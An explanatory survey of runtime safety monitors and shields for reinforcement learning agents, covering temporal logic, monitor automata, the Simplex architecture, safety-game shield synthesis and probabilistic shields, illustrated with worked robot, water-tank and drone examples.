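# Formally verified runtime safety monitors for learning agents

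## What is a runtime safety monitor, and what does it mean to verify one?

A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, reads that system's states and actions, and checks them against a rule in formal logic. Engineers have long attached such programs to aircraft, factory controllers and spacecraft software. More recently, researchers have attached them to learning agents, whose behaviour comes from experience rather than from instructions an engineer could inspect line by line. Monitors are attractive here because it may be impossible to prove much about the agent, yet quite possible to prove something about a small program between the agent and its motors.

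### The learning agent

Most agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each time step t, the agent observes its environment's state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a number, the reward rₜ₊₁.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. A policy is a function from states to actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much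 later rewards count.

At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards, and it learns what an action does by taking it. A robot that learns only from a penalty for collisions has to collide before it can learn anything. The algorithm then still has to trace the penalty back to the decision that caused it, perhaps many steps earlier (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Learning this way is harmless in a simulator but causes accidents on a real machine.

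The problem remains after training, because the agent maximises an average. Suppose a fast route earns 1 point per trip, a crash loses 100, and one fast trip in a thousand ends in a crash. The fast route is worth 0.9 points on average, so the agent will prefer it to a slow route that earns 0.5 and never crashes. A larger penalty would reverse the preference, but somebody has to guess how large, and the agent still needs crashes to learn how often they happen. Neural network policies can also fail in other ways. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists inputs unlike anything in the training data, and tiny malicious changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

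### Rules about traces

Rules about what an agent must never do apply to whole runs, so they are stated in terms of traces. A trace records what the system observed and did at each step of a run, which may be infinite. A specification defines which traces are allowed.

A safety property is a specification whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps, at which point no continuation of the trace can satisfy it. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples: the level of a water tank never falls below one litre, and whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. Checking the tank rule requires only the current water level, while checking the valve rule requires some memory of when the valve opened.

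A liveness property is one that any finite beginning of a run can still be extended to satisfy, such as "the robot eventually returns to its charger." Even after a week of wandering, the robot might go back tomorrow, so a monitor can never report a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot returns within an hour," makes it a safety property because any violation happens at a definite time.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking computer programs in 1977, is a compact notation for such rules. It adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Each operator about the future has a counterpart about the past, and *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) defines the two families side by side. For a warehouse robot, these operators might read as follows.

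| Future operator | Example | Past operator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (G) | From now on the robot stays out of the stairwell. | always in the past (H) | So far the robot has stayed out of the stairwell. |
| eventually (F) | The robot delivers the parcel at some point. | once (P) | The robot has picked up the parcel at some point. |
| next (X) | At the next step the brake is on. | previously (Y) | At the last step the brake was on. |
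| until (U) | The arm stays folded until the robot reaches the shelf. | since (S) | The arm has stayed folded since the robot left the shelf. |

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday speech, because the formula holds only if the robot eventually reaches the shelf. A variant called "weak until" doesn't require this.

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the operators in the formula G(r ∨ X g), which holds if at every step either r is true or g is true one step later. If r means "the door is shut" and g means "the alarm sounds", the formula requires an open door to set off the alarm at the next step. A monitor that evaluates the formula in this form has to wait a step after the door is open before it can give a verdict. If the rule is rewritten as "if the door was open at the previous step, the alarm sounds now", the monitor can give a verdict immediately from what it has already observed.

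This is why many monitoring tools prefer past-time rules, which also take little memory and computation. "p since q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held one step ago, so the monitor only needs to store one true-or-false value instead of the whole history. Demir and Ulus (2026) note in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* that all past operators without time bounds need only constant storage. Ulus reports that one such tool processes each observation in tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, which is negligible compared with a robot's control cycle. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends these ideas to real-valued signals with time limits.

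LTL treats time as a sequence of discrete steps, but a car moves continuously. A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. For example, a controller might set the car's acceleration ten times a second, while differential equations describe how its position and speed change in between. Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of such models.

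### Reporting and intervening

A monitor, in the narrow sense, only reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict, and a person or another component decides what to do. A shield is a monitor that also acts, either by restricting the agent to safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice with a fallback action that engineers have proved safe in advance.

A shield needs more than a monitor of the current state and a switch, because a system can still be obeying a rule when it is too late to avoid breaking it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule "never hit the wall", but it can no longer avoid doing so. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the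 safe set, which contains only states from which a given controller can keep the system obeying the rule forever.

The safe set is easy to work out for a vehicle that brakes in a straight line. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses this formula for a ground rover whose trusted controller brakes as hard as it can. With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a speed of 4 m/s, the rover needs 4 metres to stop. A shield has to intervene while the obstacle is still farther away than that, and it has to look one control cycle ahead, because an action is acceptable only if the rover could still stop after taking it. The condition "the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the obstacle" serves as an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every control cycle preserves it. Most of the work in building a shield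 is finding such a condition for more complicated systems.

Ulus proposes an intermediate approach for controllers that already predict several possible trajectories for the next few seconds and choose among them. The monitors remove the trajectories that break the rule, and the controller chooses from the rest. This doesn't require a separate safety controller, but the monitors can check only as far ahead as the controller predicts, and they can miss a violation if a prediction is wrong.

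### The Simplex architecture

The design of a shielded agent predates its use in machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture to help plants that kept running outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager refuses a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last code change had shut down the whole process. Simplex runs the new software while a trusted safety controller stands by to take over. In a demonstration, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, with any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that the edits could improve the control but could not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues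 (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in chip manufacturing.

Lui Sha explains the principle with an example about sorting a list, given in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without a proof. The fast program runs first, under a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A single pass through the output then checks that it is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

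A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to check only that the command will leave the system in a state from which a simple controller can recover. A Simplex system therefore has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted one simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the stability limits of a second controller derived from the older 747.

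The argument for safety does not depend on why the main controller is untrustworthy, and that controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers had ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The ranking makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions when it is switched off, and one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do that. The same tension between safety and interference arises in all work on shields.

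Nesti and colleagues put a neural network in the untrusted position to control a pendulum and a wheeled rover. They ran the network and the safety functions in isolated compartments of one computer, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side could not reach the trusted side. For the pendulum's monitor, they calculated a region from which the safe controller can restore balance. It is hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation for the rover, so its monitor uses limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles, and the case for its safety relies on tests. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the proof of the backup controller with checks during the run, so even the backup can be a neural network.

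### What "verified" can mean

Researchers use the word "verified" for at least three different achievements, and a system can have one without the others.

One kind of verification starts with a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, and proves that every run of the model obeys the safety rule. In Platzer's teaching example, a ball that bounces without losing energy is released at height H, and the proof shows that it never sinks through the floor or rises above H. The proof is conclusive, but only about the model. Platzer remarks that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" does not make any actual car safer. Shields for LTL rules also depend on a model, usually a coarse finite description of what the environment can do.

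Another is a proof that whenever the monitor's formula is true of the measured values, the real system is behaving in a way the model allows, so the safety proof applies to it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for deriving such formulas because any model deviates from the real world. For the ball, the formula requires, among other things, that the ball leave the floor as fast as it arrived. A real ball that lands at 5 m/s might leave at 4 m/s, and the monitor would then raise an alarm at the first bounce. The alarm is correct even though the ball is in no danger of rising too high, because the formula tests whether the ball behaves as the model allows, and the model doesn't allow it to lose speed in a bounce.

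The remaining step is to prove that the monitor's code computes the formula. The formula uses real numbers of unlimited precision, but a processor works with finite precision, so a careless program could accept an action that the formula rejects. *VeriPhy* (2018) describes a chain of tools that extends the proof to machine code.

All three proofs assume the rule is correct. If the rule leaves out a hazard, even a perfectly verified monitor will fail to flag it. Hobbs and colleagues class this as a question of validation, that is, whether people have built the right system.

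None of the three proofs shows that the learned policy itself is safe. Platzer treats learning components as unverified implementations. A policy could propose an action that leads to a collision at every step, and the theorem about the shielded system would still hold, because the shield replaces every such action. The guarantee does not cover the policy running without the shield. The model could in principle include the policy, but it would quickly become too large to handle. For ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses its advice from large precomputed tables, Platzer puts the result at about half a trillion cases. The researchers who verified ACAS X instead proved general conditions for safe advice and separately compared the tables with those conditions.

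## How does a temporal-logic rule become a shield that blocks unsafe actions?

A computer can construct a shield from a safety rule in LTL and a rough description of the agent's surroundings. It first turns the rule into a small machine that reads the trace. It then finds the situations from which the agent can keep obeying the rule forever, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of them. The construction doesn't use the agent's policy, so one shield works for any agent that faces the same surroundings and rule.

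### From a formula to an automaton

The machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states connected by arrows. Each new step of the trace moves the automaton along one arrow, and the state it reaches is its only record of the trace so far.

The water-tank valve must keep its position for three seconds after each switch. Alshiekh and colleagues express this with one formula for closing and a matching one for opening. The closing formula, G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps. An automaton for both formulas needs to track only the valve's position and whether the last switch happened one, two or at least three seconds ago. If the valve switches too early, the automaton enters an error state that it cannot leave.

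Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined a monitor for LTL rules with three verdicts. After any finite trace, the verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. Their example comes from C++, where it is risky to start a thread before the program has finished setting up the data that threads share. The rule is (¬spawn) U init, or "no thread starts until initialisation is complete". If a thread starts first, the verdict is false. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is true, whatever happens afterwards. Until one of these events occurs, the verdict is undecided, and a monitor with only two verdicts would have to give a misleading answer.

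To build the monitor, Bauer and colleagues construct one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. They mark each state from which its automaton can still accept some infinite trace, and both automata read the same observations. Once the automaton for the rule can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is false. Once the automaton for the negation can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can break the rule, and the verdict is true. The monitor therefore gives its verdict as soon as the observations determine it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that no later observation can change the verdict.

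The number of states in these monitors can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, and for some formulas even the smallest deterministic monitor is that big. Bauer and colleagues avoid one of the two exponentials by not building the whole monitor in advance. Their program tracks the set of states the two automata could be in and computes the next set when the next observation arrives. The software package *LTL3 Tools* generates monitors of this kind from formulas.

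### Rules that no monitor can settle

The requirement "Every request is acknowledged", an example from *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), sets no deadline. After any finite trace, the system might still acknowledge every request, or it might leave the next one unanswered forever, so the verdict is always "undecided".

A rule is monitorable if every finite trace has at least one continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. The table applies Bollig's classification of formulas to the warehouse robot.

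| Rule | Formula | Does every violation show up in finite time? | Does every success show up in finite time? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot always stays out of the stairwell. | G p | yes | no | yes |
| The robot docks at some point. | F p | no | yes | yes |
| The arm stays folded until the robot reaches the shelf. | p U r | no | yes | yes |
| The robot docks at some point, or its warning light stays on forever. | F p ∨ G r | no | no | yes |
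| The robot docks again and again, forever. | G F p | no | no | no |

The fourth rule is monitorable because docking at any point would settle it. But a monitor may never reach a final verdict on a monitorable rule. For example, the verdict on the stairwell rule remains "undecided" as long as the robot stays out of the stairwell, because it could still go in later.

A monitor for a non-monitorable rule is sometimes useful. Bauer and colleagues list the formula X p ∨ G F p, which holds if p is true at the next step or true infinitely often. If p is true at the next step, the monitor can return "true" and stop, but otherwise it will never reach a verdict. In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) observe that engineers usually discard such rules. They study how much of these rules a monitor can still check.

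Shields need the first kind of rule in the table, the safety property, and need it for a reason that goes beyond monitoring.

### Why the verdict "false" comes too late

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with its dock at one end. It can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps from the dock, and at each time step it moves out, moves in or waits. Every action uses one unit of charge, except waiting at the dock, which keeps the battery full. Arriving at the dock fills the battery to its capacity of 6 units. The rule is that the robot must never have zero charge away from the dock, which is written in temporal logic as G(away → charge > 0).

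Suppose the robot is 3 steps from its dock with 2 units of battery left. The monitor's verdict is "undecided", because the formula doesn't describe how batteries drain. Two steps later, the robot is one step from its dock with an empty battery, and the verdict changes to "false". This verdict is correct but comes too late to help the robot. Fisman and Sudit (2025) complain in *Runtime Consultants* that violation reports in general often come after the bad thing has already happened.

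A monitor can raise the alarm earlier if it has a model of the system. Bollig's monitors can rule out continuations that the model does not allow, so one with a model of the battery would report "false" as soon as the robot was 3 steps from home with 2 units left. That is still too late, as it was for the car two feet from the wall, because the robot can no longer get home. The mistake happened one step earlier, perhaps when the robot was 2 steps from home with 3 units and moved farther away. Before that move, "undecided" was the right verdict on the trace, since the robot could still have gone home. This robot's shield, like the rover's, therefore has to check each action before the robot takes it.

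Fisman and Sudit describe a milder remedy, a program that recommends the next action and adjusts if nobody follows the advice, as a car's navigation system does after a missed turn. A shield overrides unsafe actions and must produce an acceptable action at every step. Older enforcement programs for computer security could delay or delete a suspicious output, but a moving vehicle usually cannot wait for its next steering command.

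### The safety game

The construction needs a second automaton that describes the agent's environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It specifies which observations can follow each action, without probabilities. It must include everything the real environment might do, and it may also include behaviour that never occurs there. In the abstraction for the water tank, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The abstraction omits the heater's energy use because that affects the reward but not the rule.

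The program pairs every state of the rule's automaton with every state of the abstraction. It then merges all the combined states that break the rule into one state and all those that contradict the abstraction into another, which leaves 602 states for the water tank. These are the states of a two-player game. The system player picks an action, and the environment player picks any response that the abstraction allows. The system player loses if the game reaches a state that breaks the rule.

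The game treats the environment as an opponent, even though the real environment isn't adversarial, because an action that is safe against the worst response is safe against all of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone near some buildings. A south-westerly wind may or may not push the drone sideways, so the game lets the environment player decide each time whether it does.

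To solve the game, the program works backwards from the states that break the rule:

- D₀ is the set of states that break the rule.
- Dₖ₊₁ is Dₖ together with every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in Dₖ.

The program repeats the second step until it adds nothing new, which must happen because the number of states is finite. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed grows linearly with the size of the game graph. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system player can avoid ever breaking the rule. The shield permits an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

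### The robot and its dock

The corridor robot has 22 possible states. One is at the dock, where the battery is always full, and the other 21 combine a distance of 1 to 3 from the dock with a charge of 0 to 6. The rule concerns only the present moment, so its automaton needs no memory and the game has only these 22 states. The environment player has no choices in this version because every action has only one outcome.

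The three states with zero charge away from the dock break the rule. In round 1, the program removes the states with 1 unit at distances 2 and 3, because every action there leads to zero charge away from the dock. The state with 1 unit at distance 1 remains, since moving in reaches the dock. In round 2, the program removes the state with 2 units at distance 3. Waiting there leads to 1 unit at distance 3, moving in leads to 1 unit at distance 2, and round 1 has removed both. Round 3 removes nothing, so the program stops.

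| Distance from dock | Charge 0 | Charge 1 | Charge 2 | Charge 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks the rule | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | breaks the rule | removed in round 1 | safe | safe |
| 3 | breaks the rule | removed in round 1 | removed in round 2 | safe |

Sixteen states remain, and in all of them the charge is at least equal to the distance. This is the kind of invariant that the braking rover example required, but here the elimination produced it without anyone having to think of it.

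The table determines which actions the shield permits. At distance 2 with 3 units, the shield permits moving in and waiting but blocks moving out, because that would leave the robot at distance 3 with 2 units. At distance 3 with 3 units, the robot can't move out because the corridor ends there. Waiting would again leave it at distance 3 with 2 units, so the shield permits only moving in.

The result changes if the environment has a choice. Suppose a person may block the corridor, so that a move sometimes fails but still uses a unit of charge. If the abstraction sets no limit on this, the environment player can block the robot until the battery is empty. The elimination then takes six rounds and removes every state away from the dock, so the shield only lets the robot wait at the dock, which is safe but useless. If the engineers know that a blockage happens at most once per trip, the abstraction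 needs one extra bit to record whether it has happened. Before the blockage, the condition becomes "charge at least distance plus one", and the robot can work again. Engineers can also give blockages a probability and accept a small risk, as probabilistic shields do.

The same reasoning gives less obvious limits for the water tank, whose level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out.

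### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

If the system starts in the winning region, its safety follows by induction. Every state in the region has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in the region, since otherwise the program would have removed that state. The shield therefore always has an action to permit, and it permits only actions that keep the system in the region. The system stays there forever, and the region contains no state that breaks the rule.

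Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, at least one possible outcome lies outside the winning region, where the environment player can force a violation in finitely many steps, whatever the agent does. They then construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which each possible response has a positive probability. In that MDP, taking the blocked action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove, so any shield that permitted the action would fail in at least one environment it was supposed to cover.

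This makes the shield maximally permissive, but only relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction is too cautious, it includes dangers that do not exist, and the shield blocks actions unnecessarily. Leaving out something real is worse, because the proof does not cover anything that happens after an observation contradicts the abstraction. The construction treats that contradiction as a win for the system player.

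Both proofs use the fact that violations of a safety property happen in finite time. For the rule "the robot eventually leaves its dock", no best shield exists. Waiting one more step is always harmless, so a shield never has to forbid it at any particular step, but a robot that waits at every step breaks the rule. Fisman and Sudit describe shields as fundamentally limited to safety properties for this kind of reason. Könighofer and colleagues mention a partial remedy, in which a shield keeps the agent out of states where success has become impossible, for instance by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. The agent must still get there, which it eventually will if it keeps trying occasional random actions.

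### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of the safe actions before it chooses one. At distance 2 with 3 units, the list for the corridor robot would contain "move in" and "wait". The agent's learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Könighofer and colleagues report that several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation, have versions that can.

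A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the corridor robot picks "move out", the shield substitutes a safe action fixed in advance, such as "move in". This works even with a finished policy that nobody can modify, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues refine the method by letting the agent submit a ranking of actions. If the robot's ranking is "move out, wait, move in", the shield takes the first safe entry and the robot waits. The shield picks an action from outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

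The shield's position affects learning but not safety. The same winning region determines which actions are acceptable in either position, but a post-shield can break the link between an action and its reward.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings on an ordinary desktop computer. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. One grid had 9 by 9 cells and four bombs, and the rules forbade crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The other had 15 by 9 cells and a second robot circling the middle. Building the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards for breaking rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty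 when the shield corrected it. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score, which suggests that increasing the penalty works less well than using a shield.

In the second setting, a neural network learned to steer a simulated car clockwise around a block in a space of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Each version of the shield took 2 seconds to build. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

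In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine. One rule required it to surface before its oxygen ran out, and a second forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same. Building the shield for the water tank took less than a second. Agents with and without shields all found the best policy for saving energy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

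A later experiment by Könighofer and colleagues had similar results. A drone had to deliver packages while a second drone moved around the same space, and the researchers designed the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Averaged over five training runs, the unshielded agent reached a similar reward to the shielded agent, but only after many collisions. The shielded agent had no collisions and needed a fraction of the training time, because the shield already handled avoiding the other drone, which was the hard part of the task.

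These results support the proofs and show that a shield need not slow learning down. They provide less evidence about whether shields are practical outside simulators, because the researchers had good abstractions from the start. For the two grids, the abstraction described the world exactly. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator.

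### The growth of the state space

Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, but the size grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. One corridor robot has 22 states, while five that must avoid one another have more than 5 million joint states. A rule with memory multiplies that number again.

The main way to keep the model small is to leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule. A drone's collision shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, although the agent may need both. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. The finished shield may also be too big for anyone to inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses decision trees to explain why a shield blocks an action, and these trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than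 the shields.

### Tools in 2026

Using a shield long required connecting a specialist verification program to a learning framework by hand. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame this for the small number of applications and present a Python library, TempestPy, to fix it. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A few lines of code then wrap the learning environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. For worst-case guarantees, the user can model other actors as opponents and set the acceptable risk to zero.

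Pranger and Könighofer tried this on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably and kept getting caught throughout training.

TempestPy stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. The user also has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states, except in a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, for which Pranger and Könighofer automate both steps.

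Another line of research deals with numbers that have no upper limit. Ordinary LTL can only combine statements that are true or false, such as "the valve is open". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields for rules that contain arithmetic. In their example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y, under two rules:

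- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, y must not exceed x.

The input x can take infinitely many values, but the rules use only the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x, where y is the agent's answer. The method groups inputs by which combinations of these comparisons the agent can still make true. Here that gives three groups: numbers below 9, the number 9, and numbers from 10 upwards. The game over these groups is finite, so standard software can solve it. The shield then converts the solution back into actual numbers. In a sample run, the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers satisfy the rules. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules.

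Sometimes the elimination removes every state, and then no shield exists. This would happen to the corridor robot if a further rule required it to leave the dock every hour and the environment could block it indefinitely. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to weaken the safety requirements where possible. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way to check that a shield for a continuous state space will have a safe action available in every state. The check also covers rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as a ban on driving in loops.

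## What can a shield promise when outcomes are random?

When a person could block the corridor without limit, the shield kept the robot at its dock forever. This happens because the safety game does not account for probability, so a blockage that occurs once in a million trips counts as much as one that occurs every morning. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sensors and motors, which fail rarely but sometimes catastrophically. Leaving failures out of the model is too optimistic, but if the model allows them at any moment, the shield can permit almost nothing.

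Engineers can instead give each outcome a probability and relax the rule from "the agent never reaches a bad state" to "the probability of reaching a bad state is at most ν", where ν is a threshold such as 0.01. Setting ν = 0 gives the old rule. The relaxed rule usually also needs a time limit, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life, because an accident with the same small chance every day will almost certainly happen eventually.

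### Minimal risk

The minimal risk of a state s, written V(s), is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 if s is bad. For every other state,

V(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. A program can start with 1 for the bad states and 0 for the rest, then apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. If it stops early, the numbers are too low, which is the dangerous direction. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use versions of the method that also produce an upper bound.

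Suppose each of the corridor robot's moves fails with probability 0.1 and uses one unit of charge even if it fails. At distance 1 with 1 unit, the robot has one attempt to get home, so its minimal risk is 0.1. At distance 2 with 2 units, both moves must succeed, so the risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With 3 units at the same distance, the robot can fail once and still get home, and the risk falls to 0.028. These figures assume the robot heads straight home and then stays there.

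### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield from these numbers. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield permits an action a in state s exactly when

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

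With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 it permits any action up to twice as risky as the safest one.

At distance 2 with 3 units, the corridor robot's risk is 0.028 if it moves in, 0.19 if it waits and 0.919 if it moves out. A shield with δ = 0.1 permits risks up to 0.28, so the robot may move in or wait. With δ = 0.5 the limit is 0.056, so the robot has to move in. Since the shield compares actions with one another, it always permits at least one action, even when every action is dangerous.

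Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze full of dots. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and calculated risks over the next ten steps. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340.

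The shield designed by Könighofer and colleagues uses a fixed limit instead of a comparison, permitting any action whose risk is at most ε. In their test, a drone delivered packages between buildings while wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. Agents with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a shield. They also did better than an agent with ε = 0, which had to fly all the way around a building.

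### How small risks add up

These shields check one step at a time, which doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small model that could describe a delivery route in three stretches. The last stretch carries a 10% risk of a crash, whatever the robot does. On each of the first two, the robot can take a slow path with no risk or a shortcut with a 10% risk.

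Let the threshold be 0.2 and δ be 0.5. On the first stretch, the slow path has a risk of 0.1, all of it from the last stretch, and the shortcut has a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. That is less than twice 0.1, so the shield permits the shortcut. If the robot survives, the risks on the second stretch are the same, so the shield permits the second shortcut too. A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the threshold. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that, under their shield, a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability.

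A fixed limit has the same problem. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses four times between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time because the agent could still choose the harmless one afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action all four times, its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this knowingly. They argue that a shield that counted past risks would block actions because of dangers the agent had already escaped, and would tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. Ignoring past risk is a reasonable way to choose the next action, but it doesn't enforce the limit on the whole run that the engineers asked for. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk,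 to keep the computation manageable.

Another weakness of the δ-shield is that it never compares an action's risk with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is again 0.2 and δ is 0.5. If the two available actions have risks of 0 and 0.2, the shield blocks the second, although every policy would satisfy the rule. If the risks are 0.2 and 0.3, it permits the second, and taking that action makes the rule impossible to satisfy. Heck and colleagues prove that both failures can occur for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Probabilities were supposed to prevent excessive caution, but the δ-shield would forbid the corridor robot to leave the dock even if the risk of leaving were one in 100,000, because waiting there has zero risk.

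### Why no shield can keep both promises

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues come with two guarantees, which Heck and colleagues restate for probabilities:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent proposes, its risk under the shield is at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy's risk is already at most ν, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Both hold together when ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can provide both.

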